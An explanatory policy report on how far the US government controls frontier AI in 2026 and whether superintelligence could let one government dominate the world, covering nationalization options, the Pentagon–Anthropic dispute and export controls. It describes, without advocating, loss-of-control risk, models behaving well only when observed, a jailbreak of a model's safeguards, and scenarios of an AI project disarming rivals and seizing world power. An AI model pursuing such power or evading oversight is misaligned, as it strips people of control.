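# US government control of superintelligence: its risks, and whether Washington would want to lead the resulting world order

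## What would it mean for the US government to control superintelligence?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has publicly shown such a system, but several companies, the leading ones mostly American, are trying to build one. If one succeeds, the federal government may direct the system by owning the company, contracting with it, or deciding who may use the system. People who argue about this often misunderstand each other because "government control" can mean anything from a reporting rule to developing AI in a guarded desert compound, and those two carry very different dangers.

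### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI well beyond that level. An AGI could do a chip designer's job, while a superintelligence would produce chip designs that no human could have found and few could check. Frontier models are the most capable models at any given time.

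Many researchers expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to be short because AI research is cognitive work. Once AI systems can do the research that improves AI, each improvement makes them better researchers, and a company can run as many copies of them as its computers allow. The rapid rise in ability that would follow is called an intelligence explosion. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an AI investment fund, imagines a hundred million AGIs automating AI research and making a decade's progress in a year. Governments would have little time to respond, since a commercial product could come to upset the military balance in less time than Congress usually takes to pass a budget.

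Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Producing them takes enormous amounts of computing, but copying them takes very little, and anyone who copies them has the model. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers shape a frontier model's goals by training it, watching how it behaves and training it again, rather than by writing the goals in line by line. But a model can behave well under observation for the wrong reasons. If alignment fails in a powerful enough system, the result may be loss of control, in which the system acts against human intentions and people can no longer stop or correct it. A president could then have undisputed legal authority to switch the system off but no means of doing it.

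Some people in the field now measure the time to superintelligence in months. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports a recent warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that superintelligence is coming soon. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 analysis in the Cairo Review, says AI that improves itself without human intervention may be less than a year away, but cautions that this threshold has no agreed definition and will not be crossed in a single event like the first atomic test. Aschenbrenner predicted an intelligence explosion by 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence by 2030. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a scorecard of his forecasts, found that most of the technical ones it examined had come true or were on course by May 2026. For example, when a leading model scored 60% on GPQA Diamond,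 a set of graduate-level science questions, he expected models to master it within a generation or two, and one has since scored 94.3%. Doing well on an exam is still far from an intelligence explosion, and executives who raise money on the promise of superintelligence have a reason to believe in early dates. Even so, the officials who will have to decide who controls superintelligence may already be in office.

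### "Super Intelligence" and superintelligence

The word "superintelligence" has become confusing because the US government now uses it for AI in general. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The change covers correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, but not statutes. Giella explains that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives that humans define, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. That definition includes spam filters. Trump's order of January 2025 on AI policy, printed in the Federal Register (2025), relied on the same section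 of the US Code, so only the name has changed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, adds that the president gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

Not everyone has adopted the new term. Giella found both terms on the websites of the State and Energy departments. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve the new term for a model at or near "the high bar of super intelligence", which is close to the older usage. The mixed usage can confuse people reading government documents. The federal Super Intelligence Task Force, for example, recently issued guidance on compliance for AI in general. From here on, this report uses "superintelligence" only in its older sense, AI far beyond the best human minds.

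### Owning a company and controlling its AI

When people talk about nationalization, they usually mean government ownership, an idea that was widely discussed in 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that Trump said in June the government might take equity stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would claim 50 percent of every "systemically important" company in the AI industry, including chip makers, and use the proceeds to give every American an annual payment.

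A stake of that size would bring in money, but not necessarily control. Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, asks which forms of ownership redistribute AI's gains and which strengthen public oversight. According to Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, Washington has already bought into 40 companies in little more than a year, starting with a 9.9 percent stake in Intel that made it the company's largest single shareholder. Klaassen regards these purchases as bids for control. A large shareholder does have influence, but a 9.9 percent stake does not by itself let an official choose Intel's next chip.

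Even complete government ownership would not settle who controls the AI. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning both companies into federal agencies that provide AI as a public good. Someone would still have to decide whether the agencies took orders from the president, Congress or an independent board.

In the arms industry, the government routinely controls technology without owning the companies that develop it. Boeing, a private company, can sell stealth fighters only to the government. Private firms also help develop the components of nuclear weapons, but *Situational Awareness* points out that none may possess a finished weapon.

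Control of superintelligence depends on who decides what to train, what to tell the system to value, who may use it, and when to switch it off.

The training decision covers the timing of a training run as well as its size. Aschenbrenner imagines officials deciding whether to delay the next run by three months after ambiguous alignment tests, just as they receive intelligence reports that China has stolen the weights. The decision about values is easy to overlook but may be the most important of the four. Two systems could have the same owner, users and off switch, yet one might obey the president in everything while the other refused unlawful orders from anyone. Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over a smaller version of this problem, when the company would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

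Control over how a model is used and whether it is shut down depends on who holds its weights. A cloud company that hosts a model can cut it off, just as its developer can, but the US government cannot switch off a stolen copy running in another country. The Cairo Review therefore puts custody of the weights alongside the authority to release models and grant access to them, and treats the formal seizure of a company as only the most extreme point on a continuum of control.

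### Five arrangements, from regulation to a shared project

The table lists five arrangements, ordered by how involved governments are. A real policy would probably mix them.

| Arrangement | What to train | What it should value | Who may use it | When to switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated private firms | The company, which reports large training runs | The company, within the law | The company, except where the law forbids a customer or a use | The company, unless a regulator or court orders it |
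| Government approval of releases and users | The company | The company, though officials can withhold approval until it makes changes | The government, for each release or class of user | The government can end outside access; the company controls its internal copies |
| Public-private partnership | Company and agency, by contract | Company and agency, by negotiation | The agency for government versions, the company for commercial ones | Each for the copies it runs |
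| National project | Federal officials | Federal officials | Federal officials | The president or a delegate |
| Multilateral project | A joint body of member states | The members, by agreement | The members, by agreement | Whoever the treaty names |

Regulation mainly gives officials information. For example, the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI required developers of powerful models to report safety-test results and details of large computing clusters. But officials who know about a dangerous training run may still lack the power to stop it.

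Approval adds a veto over release, much as the Food and Drug Administration has over new medicines. But a company could still use an unreleased model internally, including for AI research, so an intelligence explosion could begin and end before anyone applied to release anything. To prevent that, officials would have to license training as well, which would also give them the decision in the first column. The United States does not require approval even for release. According to The Cairo Review, the June 2026 executive order on advanced AI rejects licensing and sets up a voluntary route for giving the government access to models before release.

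In a partnership, the government influences the company as a customer and patron. It can offer contracts, secure sites, electricity and access to classified work, and a company that depends on these will find it hard to refuse the government's requests. Boeing built the B-47 and B-52 bombers in partnership with the military, then used the technology for the 707 airliner. A superintelligence partnership might also produce separate military and civilian versions, although both could use the same model weights, whereas the bombers and the airliner were different aircraft.

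A national project is a single programme to build AGI or superintelligence under federal direction, whoever owns the companies in it. It is the only arrangement in which the government holds all four decisions. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) examines how to set up and secure such a project, and how it could fail. It draws on a year's work and more than 100 interviews with special forces operators, intelligence professionals, laboratory executives, constitutional lawyers and others. Even in a national project, the four decisions could rest with only part of the government. Neither Congress nor the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner suggests Senate confirmation for the key officials of an AI project to prevent a repeat.

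A multilateral project would divide the decisions among several states. The precedent usually cited is the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb and not to use it against others without each other's consent. Proposals for such a project on AI differ mostly in who gets a veto and over which decisions.

### Two forecasts from 2024

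How would any of this come about? Two answers from 2024 have framed most of the discussion since.

According to Fortune (2025), Aschenbrenner meant his essay to be the AI era's equivalent of the "Long Telegram", in which the diplomat George Kennan tried to alert American elites to the Soviet threat. He expected the government to act in a rush, and his models were the pandemic, when Congress went from inattention to spending more than a tenth of GDP within weeks, and the atomic bomb. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939, but Enrico Fermi then waited months for $6,000 of research money, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941.

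In *Situational Awareness*, Washington becomes alarmed about AI around 2026 or 2027, perhaps because a demonstration shows that it can help novices make biological weapons, or because Chinese spies are found to have infiltrated the AI labs. AI companies, cloud providers and the government then form a joint venture. The companies agree to merge their efforts "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are Aschenbrenner's), Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. "The Project" is under way by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner did not think this required literal nationalization, and said the companies would probably be in a position like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He presented this as a forecast, but he also argued for it at length, on the grounds that no startup could keep the model weights from Chinese intelligence and no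 chief executive should command what would at first be the most powerful military weapon.

Convergence Analysis, a research group, thought the Manhattan Project was a poor model for government control of AI. Frontier AI already had more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of people working on it, and several of the laboratories were closely integrated into some of the world's largest companies. Taking them over would provoke years of legal and political resistance and might make the country lose its technical lead. The group instead expected soft nationalization, in which the government increases its control through many separate measures without taking ownership. It listed thirteen sets of these measures, each ranging from mild to severe. For example, oversight could go from access to a company's data to permanent government liaisons inside it, and rules for staff could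 go from security clearances to, in the extreme case, conscription. The group expected officials to choose the combination that fit the current threat and to nationalize companies outright only as a last resort.

Both forecasts have weaknesses. The soft nationalization thesis is hard to prove wrong because it is broad enough to include ordinary contracts and reporting duties, which many American industries already have. Most of the obstacles it lists are also drawbacks that a sufficiently frightened government will accept. Aschenbrenner's forecast required Congress, rival companies and foreign allies to act together on a schedule. The two forecasts are more similar than their names suggest, since neither requires Washington to buy the companies. They differ on speed and on whether the laboratories end up in one programme with a single chain of command.

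So far, events look closer to soft nationalization. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that by May 2026 the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions and no coalition of democracies had formed, though defence contracting had grown. The Cairo Review says soft nationalization is "already underway" and expects the government first to gain visibility into what companies are doing, then to set conditions on what they may release, and finally to integrate their work with defence and intelligence. However, Aschenbrenner's deadline has not yet passed, and the same analysis says a full takeover could still follow a crisis, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a major training run that officials learn about too late. The clearances, secure sites and classified contracts set up under soft nationalization would then make the merger he predicted much easier.

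## How much control does Washington already have over frontier AI?

At the start of 2026, the federal government had little control over frontier models beyond what it could write into its own contracts. By July, officials had caused a company to withdraw its two most capable models worldwide and were reportedly approving the customers for other models. They relied on statutes Congress had written for other purposes and on requests that companies found hard to refuse.

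### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The year's first conflict was over contract terms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had loosened its rules for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until the 27th to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on the 26th. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this chronology from a later court opinion.

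The Pentagon had threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. It had also threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The two threats are hard to reconcile, since invoking the Act would have treated Claude as essential to the military, while the label treated it as unsafe for the military to use. It is also unclear whether the Act would have worked, because it is suited to getting more of a product that a company already sells, and the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to change its terms and perhaps retrain a model that refused certain work.

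Hegseth chose to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology in a post on social media. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). Three days later, Mortlock, Mosman and Levine pointed out in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (2026) that neither man had cited a legal authority.

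The legal authority came afterwards, from 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defence procurement law, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets officials keep risky products out of government systems. Hegseth signed a formal determination on 3 March, but Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court in its brief that it did not receive the document until 19 March. By then the department's chief information officer had ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

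The two statutes led to two lawsuits, and the courts have disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation under the procurement law in March, and in August she ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in MeriTalk) against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

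The same court upheld that designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority's central reason, as Judge Gregory Katsas wrote, was that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design so that it would not perform national security work the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). That reasoning could apply to any frontier developer that disagrees with the Pentagon about how its model may be used, because all of them shape what their models will refuse to do.

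Anthropic made much the same complaint when it asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also said Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. The petition was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

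The Pentagon has won the power to exclude a supplier, at least for now. It has removed Claude from its systems, and contractors may not use Claude on defence contracts, though this is much narrower than the ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic that Hegseth first announced. The department could do this because it had already contracted Google, OpenAI and xAI to supply models for its own AI platform. But it never got Anthropic to accept "any lawful use", and despite the label, investors valued the company at $965 billion in May.

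### The export-control letter of June

Meanwhile, other parts of the government were asking for early access to new models. On 5 May the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced that several leading developers had agreed to let it examine models before release. The agreements were voluntary, according to the accounting firm EY.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, sets up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to frontier models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers may give the government up to 30 days with such a model before other partners receive it, and may work with officials to choose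 those partners. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had declined to sign a draft whose only substantive difference, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), was that it allowed 90 days.

The order rules out mandatory licensing, but lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine wondered whether officials might use the review period to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. They also pointed out that secret thresholds would let the government widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public.

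At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mythos is good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic had offered it only to selected organizations. Fable has the same underlying abilities but more safeguards, and was open to the public. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*) because it had no way to separate foreigners from Americans at such short notice. Its less powerful models stayed available.

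Officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get past Fable's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. Anthropic thought the technique was narrow and would get similar help from other companies' models, which the government had left alone. Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic again. Others thought the company had brought this on itself. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quotes, argued that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

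The letter was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Using one on an AI model was new and had a doubtful legal basis.

The main difficulty is that the letter treated using Claude as an export. American law counts releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as exporting it to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer the weights of Fable would probably qualify. But an ordinary user sees only the answers to prompts, never the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 Commerce rule under which potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it.

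Commerce could argue that a user can take a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In distillation, someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay counters this by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules on releases to foreigners expressly exclude the running version. If the chance of laborious copying does not make sharing a program an export, it is hard to see why it should make a chat with Claude an export.

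*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies further problems with the directive. Commerce had issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and all three were still on its website. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if it already had that power. One of the two provisions that Commerce cited concerns military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the directive also covered foreign civilians with no link to those services, such as a British accountant. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the directive.

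None of this helped Anthropic in June. A company that thinks an order is unlawful usually has to obey it until a court intervenes, and Anthropic had just filed for a stock market listing, which made fighting the government especially awkward. The decision was also strikingly fast. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the letter and were not required to. That speed might be valuable in a real emergency, but it also means that very few people need to agree before a frontier model becomes unavailable.

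The government relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. Tech Policy Press thought the letter granting this exemption did little to settle the deeper questions about using export controls in this way. On the same day a second developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group, at the government's request, and had shared the group's names with officials. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, writing that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, by which he seems to have meant the government's goals rather than the developer's.

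*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that by then Anthropic had promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to assign teams of researchers to government concerns. It had also promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious jailbreaks are. The administration gave up a control that it might have lost in court and gained cooperation that no statute required. Lifting the controls also gave judges less reason to decide whether the letter had been lawful, so officials could try the same thing again.

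Export law still gave Commerce no power to stop Anthropic from training a successor, to decide that successor's values, or to shut down the copies that the company's American staff used internally. The letter led to a worldwide shutdown partly because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. With such a check, Americans could have kept using Fable, and a company that expects another such letter now has a good reason to build one.

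### Who may use restricted models

In July the government's influence appeared to spread from an emergency at one company to the routine handling of new models. Until then, Anthropic had chosen which organizations could use Mythos for defensive work under its Project Glasswing programme, and OpenAI had run a similar programme called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a CNBC report that both companies now needed government approval for their lists of partners, under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed that.

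Both descriptions could be accurate. The June order invites developers to "collaborate" with the government in selecting partners and gives officials no veto, so a company could in principle keep a name on its list over their objections. But every company had just seen how quickly Commerce could act against a model, and few executives would risk a second letter to keep one customer. The evidence here is weaker than for the June letter, which Bloomberg published in full. It comes from two unnamed people, and the White House disputes their account on the central point. The government's response to a company that refused would be stronger evidence.

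If the reports are right, this is the year's largest increase in federal control, although it received less attention than the shutdown. It also resembles the approval arrangement described earlier, except that a legislature normally sets out how approval works. When the Food and Drug Administration turns down a drug company, the company knows which standard it failed to meet and can appeal. It is unclear whether an organization left off a Gold Eagle list would learn why, or what it could do about it.

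The arrangement covers only a small class of models with unusual hacking abilities, and it begins only when a company wants to share one with outsiders.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump's executive order of 29 September renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in federal documents but gave the government no new powers. Technology executives signed a separate accord the same day (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies agreed to maintain internal controls, audits and board oversight. These are ordinary tools of corporate governance, and they leave the important decisions with the companies. An audit, for example, can establish whether a developer followed its own safety procedures but cannot make it adopt better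 ones.

The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to webindia123's *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars* (2026). The choice seems deliberate, since Vice President JD Vance said the same day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. In practice the accord is closer to regulation than it sounds, because officials can cancel the contracts of a company that ignores its promises or restrict its foreign customers.

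A few days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. Its members also include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The Force has 120 days to report, until about the beginning of February 2027. In the meantime it is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

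The body consults people and writes a report, and it cannot order a company to do anything. It matters because of what it may recommend, and the choice of leader is a clue to that. The president chose the head of the intelligence agencies, which work mostly in secret and are used to treating technology as something to keep from rivals. He could instead have chosen his science adviser or the Commerce Department, which has the technical testers and the export powers. One appointment is weak evidence, though. The list of people to consult is unusually broad for an intelligence matter, and Bessent's department already shares responsibility for the June order.

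### The independence of the government's testers

Whatever the Force recommends, the government will need people who can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Many of them work at the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISSI. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets measurement standards and does not regulate anyone. It sees unreleased models because developers have agreed to show them, and has no power of its own to demand a model or delay one.

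The Associated Press said in November that CAISSI's staff were reporting informally to a White House office. This may be less worrying than it sounds, because the centre is part of the Commerce Department and was never legally independent of the president. The White House also has good reason to want quick answers from people who have tested models like Mythos when it faces decisions about them.

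Still, an informal line of reporting leaves few records, and test results now matter a great deal. The government justified the June shutdown with a technical finding that someone could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic objected mainly that the finding was narrow and applied to its competitors too. Only a tester whom both sides trust can resolve such a dispute. If companies come to suspect that the centre's results depend on who is in favour at the White House, they can simply stop volunteering their models, which would leave the government knowing less about frontier AI than it does now.

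### The argument over nationalization

The government gained this influence without owning any of the companies. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, would go much further with their plan for federal AI agencies, but only if the markets reject the companies. The R Street Institute and the Cato Institute, two free-market think tanks, oppose nationalization.

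A good argument for public ownership is that it would bring the government's control into the open. Washington already influences who may use the best models, through letters to individual companies and unpublished lists. A federal agency would have a founding statute, a budget that Congress votes on and an inspector general. Citizens could find out what it was doing and vote against the people responsible. Today, the administration can disclaim responsibility by calling everything voluntary, and the companies can blame the administration.

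Opponents can reply that the Commerce Department has all of those features too, and they did not prevent the June letter. The officials who run an agency answer to the president, and a national AI agency's most sensitive work would almost certainly be classified. Public ownership does not guarantee that the public can see what an agency does. The budgets of the intelligence agencies, for example, are hard to follow.

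The best reason to keep the companies private is that they can then refuse the government's demands. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February, it lost its military business but kept its other customers, its staff and its two prohibitions. If it had been an agency, the president could have looked for a director who would drop the prohibitions. Competition also protected the Pentagon, which could turn to three other suppliers. With a single national developer, neither side would have had an alternative.

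Supporters of nationalization can fairly reply that nobody elected Amodei, and that another chief executive might have agreed to everything the Pentagon asked or used a powerful model for his own purposes. A company's refusal also looks like weaker protection since June, when Amodei's company, which had defied Hegseth, promised the government early access to its models. Congress could write the prohibitions on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, where they would bind both chief executives and presidents, but it wouldn't need to buy any company to do so.

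The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes, and at the May valuation Anthropic alone would cost nearly a trillion dollars. A president could not seize the company without authority from Congress. The Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from taking over the country's steel mills without it in 1952, during the Korean War. Schneier and Sanders's plan avoids much of the expense by waiting for investors to lose interest. But investors would be least likely to abandon a company that seemed close to superintelligence, so the plan is better suited to a crash in AI stocks than to an intelligence explosion.

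Skilled people might also leave. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the June letter would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China. A nationalized laboratory that required security clearances would give them a stronger reason to go. Vetting foreign-born researchers is not much use if they take what they know to a competitor, though defenders of nationalization might argue that a government should vet anyone from abroad who has access to such powerful technology.

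The events of 2026 make a better case for legislation than for public ownership. Most of what went wrong happened because officials used procurement and export laws to make decisions about AI safety. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A company that expects to survive such a process has an interest in recommending it, and a licensing law can entrench firms that already have the lawyers to comply with it. Even so, such a statute would let officials stop a dangerous model without stretching export law to treat a conversation with it as an export.

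### Which decisions the government now holds

As of December 2026, of the four decisions that make up control, the government has gone furthest in deciding who may use a model. It can exclude a developer from military work, pending a decision by the full D.C. Circuit. It has cut off foreign users once, on doubtful legal grounds, and it reportedly approves the customers for the most restricted models. Companies still decide who may use a model in most other cases, across both models and users.

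The government has some power to switch off an AI system. In June, the Commerce Department showed that it could end public access to a frontier model in an evening, but only because Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from its American ones. No official has a comparable way to shut down a copy that a company runs internally.

Companies still choose their models' values. Officials can penalise a company for its choice, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, and the D.C. Circuit has accepted a developer's influence over its model's behaviour as a reason to exclude that developer. But seven months after Hegseth's deadline, Anthropic was still defending its position in court.

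The government has no control over training. The June order and the reported approvals take effect when a model is ready to share, and the September accord depends on the companies' own boards. A developer would not need Washington's permission to begin the training run that led to superintelligence.

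## Could superintelligence give one government power over the rest of the world?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that an actor has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead in technology and other resources is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A government could have this advantage without using it. The standard is very high. The United States has the world's largest economy and strongest armed forces, yet it cannot disarm Russia or give orders to China, and it did not control the world even when it alone had the atomic bomb.

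If superintelligence did give the US government power over the rest of the world, the officials who chose the AI's values and users would be making decisions for everyone on Earth, not only Americans.

### From an AI project to a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government without anyone planning it. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the note as work in progress.

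The argument begins with who would control the AI. Even if alignment works, someone must write the document that sets out the AGI's values, interpret it when it is unclear and amend it when it needs changing. The obvious candidate is the project's governing board. By default, the board would then control the AGI and every later system the project built.

Next, an intelligence explosion would turn AGI into superintelligence while rivals still had much weaker AI. Forethought suggests that the project might then automate more than 99% of the economy, rapidly build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. The project could give this power back, for example by publishing the model, but nobody could force it to.

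The claim about obedience holds even if AI improves slowly. A model that refused unlawful orders from anyone would restrain the board only until the board retrained it.

The rest of the argument depends on the speed, scale and concentration of the intelligence explosion. Speed matters because a lead of a few months is worth more when AI is improving faster. If the explosion took three months, it would be over before a rival seven months behind had begun its own, but if it took ten years, that rival would be seven months behind throughout. Scale is how far AI improves before it reaches its limits. If progress levelled off slightly above human ability, followers would soon reach the same level. Concentration is how well the project can manage without outsiders, such as the foreign companies that make its chips.

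Forethought considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but claims only that nobody can rule out a very fast, sustained and concentrated one. That possibility is a good reason to plan for a de facto world government, but a much weaker reason to expect one.

The risk also depends on who runs the project. A private company is the least likely to end up governing the world, because its own government starts with far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. No stronger domestic body could take over a national project, although Congress and the courts might restrain it. Other countries could still try to get the model weights by threatening war or withholding parts of the chip supply.

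### The Gulf War comparison

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to make the military case. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. Attackers normally want three to five times as many troops as an entrenched defender, but the American-led coalition barely matched Iraq's numbers. It still won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

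He attributes the coalition's advantage over Iraq to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, which gave it guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A country one to three years ahead might then have as great an advantage.

A century of military progress in a decade is ten years of progress per year, so on these figures a country would need to be two or three years ahead to match the coalition's lead. A lead of seven months, about the average American lead over China in recent years, would amount to only roughly six years of military progress. Aschenbrenner thinks even a few months might be enough, because the first superintelligences could shut down a rival's forces by hacking before anyone had built a new weapon.

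The comparison also leaves out that the coalition's armies had already bought, fixed and trained with their weapons. A superintelligence might design better weapons quickly, but someone would still have to build them in large numbers. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to multiply rapidly, though he acknowledges that many frictions could slow this.

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that better planning or faster action would let an army win easily against a capable opponent. Weisiger is a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, whose Perry World House published the essay. Sensible opponents avoid being predictable, so even a perfect planner will often guess wrong. Germany conquered France in 1940 by deceiving the Allies about where its main attack would come. If French and British generals had recognized the deception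 sooner and sent troops to the Ardennes, they could have cut off the German army. An AGI might have found the best plan available, but that plan would still have been a gamble. Hacking has limits too, since an AI has no reliable way into a computer cut off from outside networks.

Speed helps more, for example by letting swarms of drones overwhelm local defences. But in Ukraine both sides have responded to drones with jamming and even netting, and any system that gives one side an edge becomes the other side's main target. An army that relied on AI-guided machines would need factories to replace them as fast as it lost them.

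Weisiger's argument is stronger against an AGI that commands forces much like today's than against Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which AI mainly contributes a new arsenal and the factories to produce it. Weisiger accepts that an army unprepared for modern battle should not fight a conventional war against an elite opponent. Much of the disagreement is therefore about industry, especially how many new weapons the leader could produce before its rivals copied them.

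Aschenbrenner and Weisiger disagree most sharply about nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors to find even the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones to sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remains. Weisiger replies that no rational leader would attempt a disarming strike while warheads are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop. Even a strike that eliminated 99% of 600 warheads would leave six, enough to destroy several cities, and the attacker could not rehearse it. A superintelligence might make such a strike possible, but a president would also have to trust that it had found every warhead.

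A country could also win a war and still be unable to govern the loser. Weisiger notes that the United States had more than enough military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to impose the form of government it wanted. Superintelligence might change this. Aschenbrenner describes millions of robotic police enforcing a dictator's rule at home. A government could also send such robots abroad, with little risk to its own citizens.

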